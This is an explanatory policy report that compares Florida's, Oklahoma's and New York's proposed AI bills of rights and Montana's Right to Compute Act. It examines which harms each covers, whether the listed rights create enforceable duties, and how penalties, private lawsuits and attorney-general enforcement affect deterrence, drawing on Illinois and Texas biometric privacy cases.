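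New York's A3265 does not mention companion chatbots, but its definition of an automated system includes software that interacts with residents. It also forbids designs with a "reasonably foreseeable possibility" of endangering anyone's safety, and a court could well apply that ban to a companion chatbot. Under Oklahoma's HB 3453, a teenager using such a chatbot would be told that she was talking to a machine, but she probably knows that already.

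Of the three charters, New York's best fits the case of a hiring tool that screens out a protected group. It would require tests for disparities before and during use, representative data, and safeguards against proxies. Oklahoma's includes a general right against bias but requires no test that would detect it. Florida's does not cover this harm. If the supermarket's program scored applicants without talking to them, the reminder about bots would not apply either, and the rejected cashier would have to rely on existing employment law without knowing that a program was involved.

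**Someone fabricates a sexual image of a real person.** Florida's list includes protection from crimes that involve altering existing images to make sexual ones. This clearly describes a boy who runs a classmate's school photograph through an app, but it fits less well if he generates the whole picture from a written description. The bill's separate rule on likeness would let the victim sue only over commercial or advertising use, so the victim could use it against a website that sold the picture but not against the boy who shared it for fun. If he could be punished at all, it would be under criminal law that exists without the charter.

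The Oklahoma right to approve such media would suit this case better, since it does not seem to require a commercial purpose. New York's bill says systems must guard against foreseeable misuse, so it could reach the company that built the app, but not the classmate. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026) reported in September that the attorney general, James Uthmeier, wanted criminal penalties for firms whose AI products people use to commit crimes.

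**A company sells what people told its chatbot.** Of the three charters, Florida's addresses this harm most clearly. It would have barred AI companies from selling or disclosing users' personal information unless they first removed anything that could reasonably link it to a person. This would have greatly extended Florida's 2023 privacy law, which applies to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that also run a big app store, a smart speaker service or an advertising business. The charter would also have covered small chatbot start-ups, which are exempt from that law.

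The committee's version of the ban, read literally, would have stopped a company from passing a user's details to the contractor that stores its data. The version the Senate passed added an exception for disclosures that federal law authorises, which may not cover that case. Another flaw is that chat logs are hard to make anonymous. Someone who tells a chatbot about her job, her town and her divorce is still easy to recognise after the company deletes her name.

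New York's bill contains no outright ban. Companies would have to respect people's decisions about the transfer of their data "to the fullest extent possible", which is open to interpretation, and data from anyone under eighteen would count as sensitive. Oklahoma's opt-out covers only the use of data in AI models, so a company could honour it and still sell the logs to an advertiser.

**A highly capable model contributes to large-scale harm.** None of the three charters was written with a case in mind such as a model helping someone attack a water supply. New York's comes closest, since it requires testing before use and forbids foreseeable danger to communities as well as individuals. But the bill has no special tests for dangerous abilities and no rule about protecting a model from theft. Florida's list promises protection from crimes whether or not the criminal uses AI, but this adds little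 after an attack has happened. Some states regulate the most capable models through separate laws.

These gaps exist partly because the charters give rights to individuals, and a right works best when the person who holds it can notice a problem and complain. Large-scale harm may have no identifiable victim until it is too late to prevent, so prevention depends on duties that developers owe to the public as a whole. A charter can include such duties, as New York's testing requirement shows, but they would have to be written specifically for large-scale harm.

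### How definitions narrow the protection

Florida's strongest protections for minors apply only to a "companion chatbot", which the bill defines as a system that remembers earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asks emotional questions without prompting, and keeps up a continuing dialogue with the user. Because the features are joined by "and", a chatbot apparently needs all three to qualify. A general-purpose assistant that remembers a teenager's worries but never raises them first might fall outside the definition, and a company could avoid it by switching off the unprompted questions.

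The bill then excludes four kinds of product:

- Chatbots used only for customer service, a business's internal work, or research and technical help.
- Characters in video games and theme parks, as long as they keep to the game or park and stay away from mental health, self-harm and sexual material.
- Stand-alone voice assistants that do not build a relationship with the user or tend to provoke emotional responses.
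- AI teaching tools in schools, which come under separate rules on parental notice and access.

The exclusion for games and parks is carefully drafted, because it stops applying to a character that starts to discuss self-harm. The exclusion for schools is riskier. A lonely pupil may confide in an AI homework tutor, whose operator would not have to send the parent the alert that a companion chatbot platform must send. Parents would have access to the pupil's account, but they would have to check it themselves.

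The rules for minors also cover only account holders whom the platform has reason to believe are Florida residents, defined as people who have lived in the state for more than six of the past twelve months. A child who moved to Florida in the spring might not be covered until the autumn. The hourly reminder applies much more widely, to nearly any bot and anyone who lives in the state, with an exception for bots that only a business's own employees use.

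New York's bill takes the opposite approach. It defines an automated system to include almost any software that affects residents, then limits the rights to systems that could "meaningfully impact" civil rights, equal opportunities, or access to critical resources and services. The rights would cover a program that ranks tenants but probably not one that recommends films. The bill doesn't define "meaningfully", and its critical resources include healthcare, safety and honest information about goods, so a determined lawyer could bring many systems within its scope.

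The clause also applies the rights only against developers, so it is unclear whether they apply against the supermarket. The findings add to the uncertainty because they describe systems that decide "without human intervention", while the definition also covers systems that only assist a human. A company that keeps a manager in the process would surely cite the findings to argue that its system is not covered.

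### Laws that protect the use of AI

Montana has a much stronger version of Florida's right to use AI. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) records that Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025. The act protects people's use of computers, including AI, from the government, but it does not protect people from AI, even though its name sounds like that of an AI bill of rights.

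Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), state and local government restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of computing tools must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that this is strict scrutiny, the toughest standard courts apply. The act's examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud and protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly spread deepfakes, but they don't include preventing discrimination or protecting privacy. The list is open-ended, so a court could still accept those interests, but an agency that wanted to regulate hiring tools would have to argue that its interest qualifies.

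The act places one duty on organisations that use AI. If an AI system controls critical infrastructure, its deployer must write a reasonable risk management policy, but may do so after the system is running. The bill's original title included a requirement that such systems can be shut down, which legislators replaced with the policy requirement.

The act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could probably override it by passing a conflicting AI law, though cities and state agencies could not. But the legislature also declared that the right follows from the property and free expression clauses of the state constitution. If a court agreed, the right would bind the legislature as well.

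Supporters see right-to-compute laws as a defence against overregulation. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, the conservative advocacy group ALEC Action counted more than 100 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and argued that many would lead to "micromanagement" of developers and users. The industry group NetChoice told legislators in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) that the rights to speak and own property now depend on the right to use technology. By ALEC Action's account, New Hampshire would have been the second state with such a law, apparently after Montana. The bill went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

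A law like Montana's would help the woman who applied to be a cashier if her city tried to stop residents from using AI to write job applications. But it would give her no claim against the supermarket that scored her. If the city ordered employers to test their hiring tools for bias, the supermarket could cite the same law to challenge the order.

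## Whether a listed right creates a duty

A charter can cover a harm without requiring any company to change its conduct, because the rights it lists may be only declaratory. Readers can usually tell from the text alone whether a listed right creates a duty.

### A test for the text

For each right in a charter, look for the answers to four questions:

1. Who must act? The text should name a kind of person or organisation and define it.
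2. What must they do? An outsider should be able to check whether they did it.
3. What triggers the duty? It could be the start of a conversation, a parent's request or a rejected application.
4. What follows if they fail? It could be a penalty, a lawsuit or an order to withdraw the system.

Florida's SB 482 lists a right to know whether one is talking to a human being or to AI, but the listed right doesn't specify who must tell people, how, when, or what happens if they aren't told. The bill's chatbot notice rule does. It applies to any "operator", meaning anyone who owns, runs or offers a bot to people in the state. The operator must display a prominent message when the conversation starts and at least once an hour after that. If it doesn't, the state's Department of Legal Affairs, headed by the attorney general, can seek a civil penalty.

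Another quick check is to cross out the list of rights and see whether anyone's obligations change. In Florida's bill, no company's would.

### Why courts rarely supply what is missing

In 1964 the U.S. Supreme Court encouraged judges to fill the gap with whatever remedies a statute's purpose required, but it later abandoned that approach. The newest leading authority is *FS Credit Opportunities Corp. v. Saba Capital Master Fund, Ltd.*, decided 6–3 on 11 June 2026. Saba, an investment firm, had sued several funds that restricted the votes of large shareholders. It relied on a federal law under which a court may not refuse to cancel an unlawful contract "at the instance of any party". Justice Barrett's majority opinion held that this wording governs what a judge may do in an existing case but does not give anyone the right to sue.

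The majority first looked for "rights-creating language" that protects a particular class of people. It then looked at how else the statute provides for enforcement. If a legislature has assigned enforcement to an agency, or has expressly allowed lawsuits under some provisions, courts will usually conclude that it did not mean to allow other lawsuits.

A charter does well on the first part of this test, since a sentence that begins "Residents are entitled" is plainly about the people it protects. Florida's bill does badly on the second part. It gives most enforcement to the Department of Legal Affairs and expressly allows lawsuits on behalf of minors under one section. New York's bill does even worse, because it expressly rules out private suits.

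The decision concerns federal statutes, and state courts have their own rules for state laws, but Florida's rule is similar. In *Murthy v. N. Sinha Corp* (1994), the Supreme Court of Florida considered whether the state's licensing law for builders let people sue the individual who qualifies a building company for its licence. According to a later summary by the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2019), that individual did have a legal duty to supervise the company's projects, but nothing in the statute suggested that people could sue over it. Under Florida's rule, the legislature's intent matters more than whom the duty benefits.

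Florida's legislature can allow lawsuits when it wants to, and it has done so in the chapter of state law where the charter would have gone. The Florida Senate's *Private right of action* (2015) records a provision in that chapter under which an aggrieved person "may bring an action".

These cases are about who may sue. A missing duty is a more basic problem, because even if a court let the rejected cashier sue, it could not find the defendant liable unless the defendant had failed to do something the law required. The Supreme Court's reason for not creating rights to sue, that judges should interpret statutes and not add to them, applies at least as strongly to creating duties.

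### Florida's twelve rights

Florida's list begins by declaring that residents "are entitled to certain rights". Its final clause undoes much of this by providing that residents may exercise the rights "in accordance with existing law" and that the section does not create "new or independent rights or entitlements".

The clause was in the committee's version of the bill and remained in it after the floor vote. The Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2026) shows that senators adopted two amendments on 4 March, one to the rules on selling data and one to the rules on AI teaching tools. The Senate's engrossed text, which includes both amendments, has the same list and clause.

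The bill's supporters described it in grander terms. In the proclamation that put the charter before the special session, DeSantis (2026) wrote that the legislature must "safeguard the rights and well-being of our citizens" by establishing it. *The AI Bill of Rights* (2026), a briefing for legislators by the campaign group The Alliance for Secure AI, stated more frankly that its summary of six rights "is not new law in itself", although its cover said the bill would write those rights into state law.

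The clause has a sensible purpose. The list introduces its twelve rights with the words "including, but not limited to", so without the clause a lawyer could have argued for a thirteenth. The clause also applies only to its own section. The duties elsewhere in the bill would have taken effect on 1 July 2026 and become part of the existing law that residents could use.

The table traces each right to whatever would have given it force.

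| Listed right | What stands behind it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Use AI to improve one's own life and other people's | No section of the bill | Nobody has to allow or provide anything |
| (b) Supervise and limit one's child's use of AI | Duties on companion chatbot platforms, schools and suppliers of AI teaching tools | Any duty on makers of other AI products |
| (c) Know whether one is talking to a human or to AI | Notice at the start and every hour | Accounts that a person and a program run together |
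| (d) Know about data collection; expect companies to protect and anonymise data | Ban on selling or disclosing identifiable data | Any duty to tell people about collection |
| (e) Sue over commercial use of one's likeness | Amended likeness law | Little, since the right covers only remedies the law authorises |
| (f) Protection from crimes such as fraud and stalking | Existing criminal law | Any new offence |
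| (g) Protection from crimes involving altered sexual images | Existing criminal law | Any new offence |
| (h) Know whether a political advertisement used AI | Existing election law, as far as it goes | Any duty in the bill to label advertisements |
| (i) Sue over defamation that involves AI | Existing defamation law | Any new claim |
| (j) Stop companion chatbots from playing copyrighted characters | No section of the bill; federal copyright law | Any duty on the platform |
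| (k) Stop companion chatbots from playing living people | No section written for it; the likeness law may cover some commercial uses | Any duty that covers non-commercial uses |
| (l) Stop generative AI from using copyrighted characters | No section of the bill; federal copyright law | Any duty on the developer |

Only four of the twelve listed rights, (b) to (e), connect to duties in the same bill, and only loosely. The duty connected to (d) would still let a company record a user's voice without telling her and keep the recording under her name for years. The company would have to make the data anonymous only before selling or disclosing it. For (e), the bill mostly clarifies existing law. Florida already barred the commercial use of a person's name or likeness without consent, and the bill adds a subsection about likenesses that generative AI creates.

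The rights about crime, political advertisements and defamation depend on laws outside the bill. Rights (f) and (g) make clear that fraud committed with AI is still fraud, but it would have been hard to argue otherwise even without them. Perry (2026) reports, in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, that on 8 September 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called for a change to criminal law itself, with criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in criminal activity. Unlike right (f), his proposal identifies who would be punished.

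The rights about copyrighted characters are the oddest. They belong to residents, and under the bill only an individual can be a resident. Read literally, the bill would give any Florida resident the right to stop a chatbot from playing a cartoon character, but not the film studio that owns the character. The studio could still sue under federal copyright law, as it could without the charter. Right (k) has slightly more legal support. A platform that used a real singer's name to sell chats with an imitation of her might break the likeness law, but a man who privately set up a chatbot to imitate his former girlfriend probably would not.

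Some of the bill's firmest duties match no listed right. The bill would have barred state agencies from knowingly buying AI from companies controlled by a "foreign country of concern", such as China or Russia, and required suppliers to swear under penalty of perjury that they were not such companies. One of the amendments of 4 March would have stopped schools from giving pupils AI teaching tools before grade 6, except under staff supervision or to help with English or a disability. The list is therefore a poor guide to the bill, because it includes rights that create no new duty and omits duties that would have changed what schools and agencies do.

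### Oklahoma's list and New York's duties

Oklahoma's HB 3453 fails the test more completely. It appears to name nobody who must honour the rights and to set no penalty for ignoring them, though it does define a "real person" as "an actual biological human being". Its sponsor, Jeff Boatman, said it "empowers Oklahomans", according to Southwest Ledger's *Bills address ‘right to know’ regarding artificial intelligence*. The bill's official cost estimate was $0, which is consistent with a law that gives no agency anything to do, but a law that put duties only on companies might also cost the state very little.

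The trade association CCIA nevertheless asked the committee to limit "liability" under the bill. It may have worried that a court or a later legislature would attach consequences to the rights, or it may have been reusing arguments from its campaigns against stricter bills.

House members seem to have regarded the text as unfinished and voted for it partly to continue discussions. On the day they passed it 89–0, they also struck its title, according to Plural Policy's *HB 3453* (2024). An Oklahoma bill needs a title to become law, so legislators often strike the title to make sure the bill comes back for more work.

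A more recent Oklahoma bill would create a duty by specifying who must act and what happens if they don't. According to BillSponsor's summary, *Oklahoma Senate Bill 1521* (2026), it would require operators to make disclosures and take precautions for minors, with enforcement by the attorney general and a civil penalty. The House passed the bill on 29 April 2026.

New York's A3265 is harder to classify because it contains duties, many of them demanding. Designers, developers and deployers must take "proactive and continuous measures" against algorithmic discrimination. They must also respect people's decisions about their data and explain outcomes in plain language. A system that fails the safety requirements must not be deployed, or must be withdrawn if it is already in use.

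The New York State Assembly's bill only partly answers the first question in the test. It names those three groups in its sections on discrimination, data and explanation, but names nobody in its section on safe and effective systems. Under that section, systems "shall undergo pre-deployment testing", but it doesn't specify whether the firm that wrote the hiring program or the supermarket that bought it must do the testing. The section on human alternatives has the same gap. A court could fill it from context, but the two companies would have reason to blame each other, and the bill's inconsistency about whom its rights and penalties cover would help them both.

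The second question is often just as open. The bill requires systems to be "safe and effective" for their intended use and to operate in "an equitable manner". Taken literally, its ban on designs that could foreseeably endanger someone would cover an ambulance's navigation software, which will foreseeably sometimes choose the slower road. Another sentence requires systems in sensitive fields such as employment to include training for the residents who interact with them, which could entitle a job applicant to training in how the scoring program works. No court would read the bill quite so literally, so a judge would have to decide what these sentences mean.

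### Breadth against precision

A3265's general wording would cover dangerous products that nobody foresaw when its sponsors wrote it, while a company could design around the definition of companion chatbots in Florida's rules for minors. A general duty also makes it harder for a company to follow the letter of the law while ignoring its purpose, as a Florida operator could do by sending the hourly message and changing nothing else about its product.

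When a law is worded generally, nobody knows in advance what it requires. A large software firm can pay lawyers to guess and can afford to be cautious, but a small one may do too much or too little. The attorney general chooses which cases to bring and judges decide them one at a time, so the meaning of "effective" might take years to settle. An applicant rejected before then would get little benefit from the eventual ruling.

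Legislatures often deal with vague wording in a statute by letting an agency write detailed rules. New York's A3265 doesn't give any agency that power. Florida's bill is less vague, yet under it the Department of Legal Affairs could have adopted rules for each of the sections on minors, bots and data. The lack of rulemaking power seems a more serious defect in New York's bill than the vagueness itself.

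Parts of Florida's bill are imprecise. Platforms must take "reasonable measures" to keep harmful material from minors, and the bill helps define these by letting a platform show that its controls match a recognised framework. It cites "the National Institute of Standards and Technology AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 42001" as though this were one document. These are two documents from different bodies, and the NIST framework is so flexible that matching it may not prove much. Still, citing an outside standard is a reasonable way to give companies something they can check alongside a general duty. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's complaint that the bill was too vague applies much more to its list of rights than to its duties.

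### A parent in Florida

Suppose SB 482 is law, and a father in Tampa learns that his 15-year-old daughter has been talking for weeks with a chatbot that plays her boyfriend. Assume the family has lived in Florida for years and the app meets the definition of a companion chatbot platform.

The father may first look at the list of rights, which gives him the right to "supervise, access, limit, and control" his daughter's use of AI but doesn't identify whom to write to. The section on minors forbids the platform to let her hold an account without a parent's consent, so he can write to the platform.

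The bill does not say how a platform must check ages, and the penalties under this section apply only to knowing or reckless violations. If his daughter entered a false birth date and the platform had no reason to doubt it, the department probably could not punish the platform. The rule about hourly notices has no such condition, so in this respect the bill is stricter about reminding adults that they are talking to a bot than about keeping children off companion apps.

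The father then writes to the platform to say that she is 15. The platform can no longer claim that it didn't know her age, and if he consents to the account, it must give him the parental controls. These let him read her conversations, set daily limits, choose the days and times when she may use the chatbot, block her contact with other account holders, and get alerts about self-harm.

If the father would rather close the account, the bill lets him request deletion only if he has already consented to the account. The platform must then delete it within 10 business days. A parent who never consented has to rely on the general ban and on a separate duty to close accounts. That duty applies only if the platform already treats the user as a minor when it targets content or advertising, and the user has 90 days to dispute the closure. Oddly, the father might get a faster result by consenting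 and then asking for deletion the next day. His daughter could have the account closed within five business days if she asked the platform herself.

A legislature could easily fix these drafting mistakes, and readers can find them only because the duties are so specific. The father would still benefit considerably. If the platform refused to show him the conversations, he could cite the exact provision it had violated, the department could act, and his daughter would have her own claim.

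Senator Erin Grall said that legislators had "lulled parents into believing that we are actually protecting children", as quoted in WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026). Her criticism is too harsh on the section about minors, but it is fair about right (b), which mentions AI in general. If the girl had confided in a general-purpose assistant outside the definition, her father would have had the same listed right but no power to see any of her messages.

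### A rejected applicant in New York

If A3265 were law and the supermarket that rejected the woman who wanted to be a cashier were in Buffalo, her case would clearly fall within the bill's subject. The program helped to make a decision, the bill lists employment among the equal opportunities it protects, and the program can "meaningfully impact" who gets a job. The table shows what she would be owed.

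| What she is owed | Who must provide it | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a program is in use and who is responsible for it | Designers, developers and deployers | Whether she gets it before she applies or after |
| An explanation of how and why it contributed to her rejection | Designers, developers and deployers | How much detail is "meaningful" and "proportionate" to the risk |
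| A person who reconsiders the decision | Nobody named | How soon, and what counts as a remedy |
| A view of the impact assessment, including tests for disparities | Nobody named | How large a gap is acceptable, and what would justify it |

She writes to the supermarket, which replies that a program from an outside firm scored her application, and that her experience and availability put her below the threshold. This explanation is true and easy to understand, but it doesn't tell her how much each factor counted or whether a gap in her employment lowered the score. It may or may not be lawful. The bill requires an explanation to be "technically valid" and meaningful to her, and she and the supermarket could each cite those words to support their position.

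She then asks for the test results, which show that the program scores women lower than men on average. The bill counts only an "unjustified" difference as discrimination, and the software firm says this one reflects experience on the tills, which is a fair thing to score. The bill has no numerical threshold and no list of acceptable reasons. She can't ask a court to decide whether the firm is right, because only the attorney general can bring a case under the bill.

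A3265 would still have made a difference to her, because she would have known about the program and might have used what she learned in a claim under ordinary employment law. But she couldn't have told from the text whether either company had violated it, as the father in Tampa could.

A rival bill, Senate Bill 1169, covers less but would help her more. It would require independent audits of high-risk AI systems and let both individuals and the attorney general sue, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169* (2025). The state Senate passed it in June 2025, and after it died in the Assembly, the Senate sent it there again on 3 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems* (2025). A3265 has no matching bill in the Senate, as the New York State Assembly's *A03265 Summary* shows.

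### The case for declaring rights anyway

A defender of declaratory rights can accept all of this and still want the list. On this view, a right that binds nobody today still helps judges interpret unclear laws, guides agencies and gives later legislators something to build on.

The point about judges has some force, because Florida's clause forbids using the list to create new rights but doesn't seem to forbid using it to interpret the duties. Suppose a chatbot remembers a teenager's worries and keeps up a long dialogue but only occasionally asks an unprompted question about her feelings. If Florida's definition could be read either way, a judge might choose the wider reading because the same bill declares that parents have a right to supervise their children's use of AI. This may be the only legal effect the list would have had. It would matter only in close cases, since no reading of SB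 482 would give a rejected job applicant an explanation.

The point about agencies is weak for Florida's bill, which grants rulemaking power section by section and grants none in the section that lists the rights. The federal Blueprint is a better example because it shaped a binding memo, but its technical companion gave officials far more to copy than a list with one sentence per right.

Oklahoma's record is consistent with the theory that a list of rights leads to later statutes. In 2024 its House passed a list that included a right to know about AI, and in 2026 it passed a bill that required chatbot operators to disclose the use of AI. But California passed a chatbot law without first adopting a list like Oklahoma's, and by 2026 legislators in many states were worried about chatbots and children. Oklahoma's legislators might well have written the 2026 bill without the 2024 list.

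The Alliance for Secure AI defended such lists more modestly, saying they put into plain English the protections people already expect. If a neighbour posts a fake AI-made recording of a woman confessing to theft, she may not know that ordinary defamation law could help, and a well-publicised list might prompt her to see a lawyer. That is a real benefit, but the attorney general could also provide it with a web page.

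The same publicity creates the danger that worried Grall, because people who hear about a right to control their children's use of AI will not usually read as far as the clause on existing law. A legislature could easily reduce that danger by printing, beside each right, the section that enforces it. In Florida's bill, rights (b) to (e) would have had a section of the same bill beside them, and a parent could have seen that the other eight had no section of the bill beside them.

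## Who enforces the duties and whether penalties deter

A company has a financial reason to perform a duty only if it expects a violation to cost more than compliance. The expected cost of a violation depends on who can bring a case, how large the penalty is, and how often violators pay it.

### The attorney general and the private lawsuit

An attorney general can demand documents, act for people who don't know that a company has wronged them, and negotiate for millions of users at once. These powers would suit the case of the rejected cashier, who may never learn that a program scored her. Attorneys general can also obtain very large sums. *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (Vollers, 2026) reported in August that Meta had agreed to pay 47 states, not including Florida, up to $17.1 billion over child safety.

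The weakness of this route is that the office can usually ignore a complaint. If it neglects a law, the people the law protects may have no other way to enforce it. New York City's weakly enforced law on hiring tools shows that neglect is a real risk.

A private lawsuit doesn't need an official's approval, but one person's loss is often too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Legislatures can solve this by letting victims claim statutory damages, a fixed sum that doesn't require proof of how much they lost, and by making a losing company pay the winner's legal fees. Lawyers can then combine thousands of small claims in a class action. But these features also attract lawyers to cases in which nobody suffered much.

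### What each charter allows

The table compares the penalties in Florida's SB 482 and New York's A3265, using the committee text from the Florida Senate and the bill text from the New York State Assembly. It omits Oklahoma's HB 3453, which apparently has no penalties.

| Duty | Who can bring a case | Amount | Must the violation be knowing or reckless? | Time to cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida: minors' use of companion chatbots | The department | Up to $50,000 per violation; punitive damages possible for a consistent pattern | Yes | 45 days if the department agrees; none if the platform knowingly or wilfully disregarded the user's age |
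| Florida: minors' use of companion chatbots | Someone acting for a minor account holder | Up to $10,000, plus costs and legal fees | Yes | None |
| Florida: notice that a bot is not human | The department | Up to $50,000 per violation | No | 45 days if the department agrees |
| Florida: sale or disclosure of personal data | The department | Up to $50,000 per violation | No | 45 days if the department agrees |
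| New York: all duties | The attorney general | At least three times the damage caused | No | None |

If the department gives a Florida company time to fix a violation and the company does so, the department can't sue over it. But the bill doesn't protect the company from a minor's own claim. If the father in Tampa found that a platform had recklessly let his daughter open an account, he could still sue on her behalf after the platform had fixed the problem.

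He would have to sue within a year of when he knew, or reasonably should have known, of the violation. Since only a minor account holder can benefit, the claim might also end when she turned 18. Florida's section caps the award at $10,000, while California's companion chatbot law gives users their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. If the family had spent $60,000 on psychiatric care, Florida's section would cover at most a sixth of it, although the bill leaves them free to sue under other law, such as negligence.

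Adults could not sue over missing notices or sold data. They could sue under the likeness section, where damages can include a reasonable royalty.

The New York formula is harsh when a violation causes a large, provable loss. If an unlawful score cost the cashier $4,000 in wages, the supermarket would owe the state at least three times her loss, or $12,000, though she would receive none of it. If the violation was a missing notice that caused her no loss, the minimum penalty would be zero. A court could go higher, but the bill gives no fixed sum to start from.

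A penalty of three times the harm makes up for unpunished violations only if the state penalises at least one violation in three. If it penalises one in ten, a company that causes $4,000 of harm with each violation can expect to pay $1,200 per violation.

### When breaking the law pays

In the simplest model of deterrence, a company gains by breaking the law when C > p × F, where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance of a penalty, and F is the size of the penalty. The company breaks even when p = C / F.

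Suppose a companion chatbot firm has 1,000 accounts belonging to Florida children whose parents never consented. Age checks and parental controls would cost it $150,000, and it would lose $50,000 in revenue from children whose parents refused, so C is $200,000. Suppose also that the state could prove the firm was reckless. These figures are made up, but the $50,000 maximum penalty comes from the bill.

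| Assumption about the penalty | What the firm pays if the state acts | Chance of a penalty at which the firm breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Each account is a violation, and the state collects the maximum | $50 million | 0.4 per cent |
| Each account is a violation, and the state settles for 1 per cent of the maximum | $500,000 | 40 per cent |
| The whole failure is one violation | $50,000 | None; even a certain penalty costs less than complying |
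| The department lets the firm cure, and it does | Nothing | None; the firm can wait for the letter |

The maximum penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations, which the bill doesn't explain. Counting each account as a separate violation makes the maximum a thousand times larger for the same conduct. Under the notice rule, if 1,000 people each chat for two and a half hours a day with a bot that never identifies itself, its operator misses 3,000 notices a day and could face a maximum of $150 million daily. A judge is unlikely to award that much, so the maximum is more useful for pressing an operator to settle than for predicting the penalty.

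The enforcement rate matters just as much. A 1 per cent chance of paying a $50 million penalty costs a firm $500,000 on average, more than it would spend on complying. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the average cost falls to $50,000 and the firm saves money by ignoring the law.

A cure period weakens deterrence because a company can put off complying until the state writes to it. If the department granted time to cure in half of all cases, the break-even chance at the maximum penalty would double to 0.8 per cent. For missing parental consent, however, the cure period would help only a platform that was reckless about the child's age, because a platform that knew the age gets no time to cure and one that was merely careless faces no penalty under that section.

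Large penalties may also be impossible to collect. A start-up with $2 million can't pay $50 million, so its break-even chance is 10 per cent rather than 0.4 per cent. For such a firm, private claims might matter more. If 20 of the 1,000 children each won $10,000, the awards would cancel out what the firm had saved by not complying, even before legal fees.

The model leaves out bad publicity, nervous investors and managers who obey laws on principle, so it probably understates compliance. It also assumes that a company can estimate p, which is hard to do for a new law.

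### Faces and fingerprints in Illinois and Texas

Illinois and Texas both restrict how companies collect biometric data, such as fingerprints and scans of facial geometry, but only Illinois lets the people affected sue. Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company needs a person's written consent to collect this data. Victims can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual damages if those are higher. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that victims can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

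Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over software that recognised faces in users' photographs, and Google agreed to pay $100 million over a similar feature. In November 2021, months after a judge approved its settlement, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion face templates. The lawsuit was probably only part of the reason, because Facebook also faced public criticism and uncertainty about regulation elsewhere. As a direct result of a lawsuit under the Illinois act, Clearview AI, which built a search engine for faces, agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide.

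Critics complain that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act produced too many lawsuits, often against ordinary employers that used fingerprint scanners. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company commits a new violation with every scan. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe about 9,500 workers more than $17 billion, but later settled for about $9.4 million. In August 2024 the state amended the act so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method. At $5,000 each, 9,500 workers could then claim at most $47.5 million. The amendment seems sensible because it greatly reduced the potential damages while keeping the right to sue.

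Texas's 2009 biometric privacy law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state attorney general can sue. The state first sued under the law in 2022, when it accused Meta of violating it through a Facebook photo feature. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. In 2025, Google agreed to pay about $1.4 billion over several privacy claims, including biometric ones.

Meta paid the equivalent of roughly $50 per resident in each state, so Texas's lawsuit was no weaker than the private one. But it came much later. Private plaintiffs sued Facebook in 2015, and the company had already announced the end of the feature when Texas filed its case. The Texas lawsuit therefore can't explain the withdrawal, although fear of one may have contributed. For thirteen years, a company that ignored the Texas law would have been right to expect no lawsuit, and in the simple model even a billion-dollar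 penalty deters little if companies don't expect it.

### Florida's earlier bill of rights

The Florida Digital Bill of Rights, the state's 2023 privacy law, is the closest available test of SB 482's enforcement terms. The Florida Senate's *Enforcement and implementation by the Department of Legal Affairs* (2025) shows the same $50,000 maximum penalty, the same optional 45-day cure period, and no private lawsuits over privacy. Some of the law's terms are stricter than SB 482's. Violations that involve a known child get no cure period, and they are one of three kinds of violation for which the state can triple the penalty. A company that wilfully disregards a child's age is treated as knowing it.

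The law covers few companies because of its $1 billion revenue threshold. An advertising business above that threshold is covered only if it earns half its revenue from digital ads (Berlinger and Peleg, 2025, *Florida Enters the Privacy Enforcement Realm*). One exception is the rules on selling sensitive data, which also apply to smaller businesses (Anderson, *Florida and Texas Privacy Laws Regulations and Enforcement Update*).

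The department has to publish its enforcement figures each year. The table combines the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Florida Attorney General's *Florida Digital Bill of Rights Annual Enforcement Report*.

| | July–December 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and inquiries from consumers | 787 | 1,496 |
| Closed because the law did not cover them | 191 | 685 |
| Closed as legally insufficient | None reported | 568 |
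| Initial inquiries to companies | 24 | 60 |
| Notices of alleged violation | None reported | 186 |
| Notices resolved without a lawsuit | None reported | 64 |
| Lawsuits | 0 | 1 |
| Penalties | 0 | 0 |

In eighteen months, 2,283 complaints and inquiries led to one lawsuit and no penalties. In 2025 the department closed more than four-fifths of them without sending a notice, which suggests that many people believed the law gave them more rights than it did. That mistake is easy to make when a law called a "bill of rights" excludes most businesses.

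The 64 resolved notices may still have helped people. Most of the complaints under review came from people who wanted to find out whether a company held their data or to see that data, and a letter from the state may have been enough to get them an answer. The reports don't describe what the companies did. At best, the figures show that the law corrects violations after someone complains, but gives companies little reason to comply earlier.

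The single lawsuit was filed by Florida on 13 October 2025 against Roku, which makes streaming devices and software. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, called it the first major enforcement action under the law. The state alleged that Roku had collected and sold children's viewing habits, voice recordings and precise locations without the required parental consent. The two sides announced a settlement on 26 June 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Florida AG and Roku Resolve Children's Data Privacy Enforcement Action* (2026).

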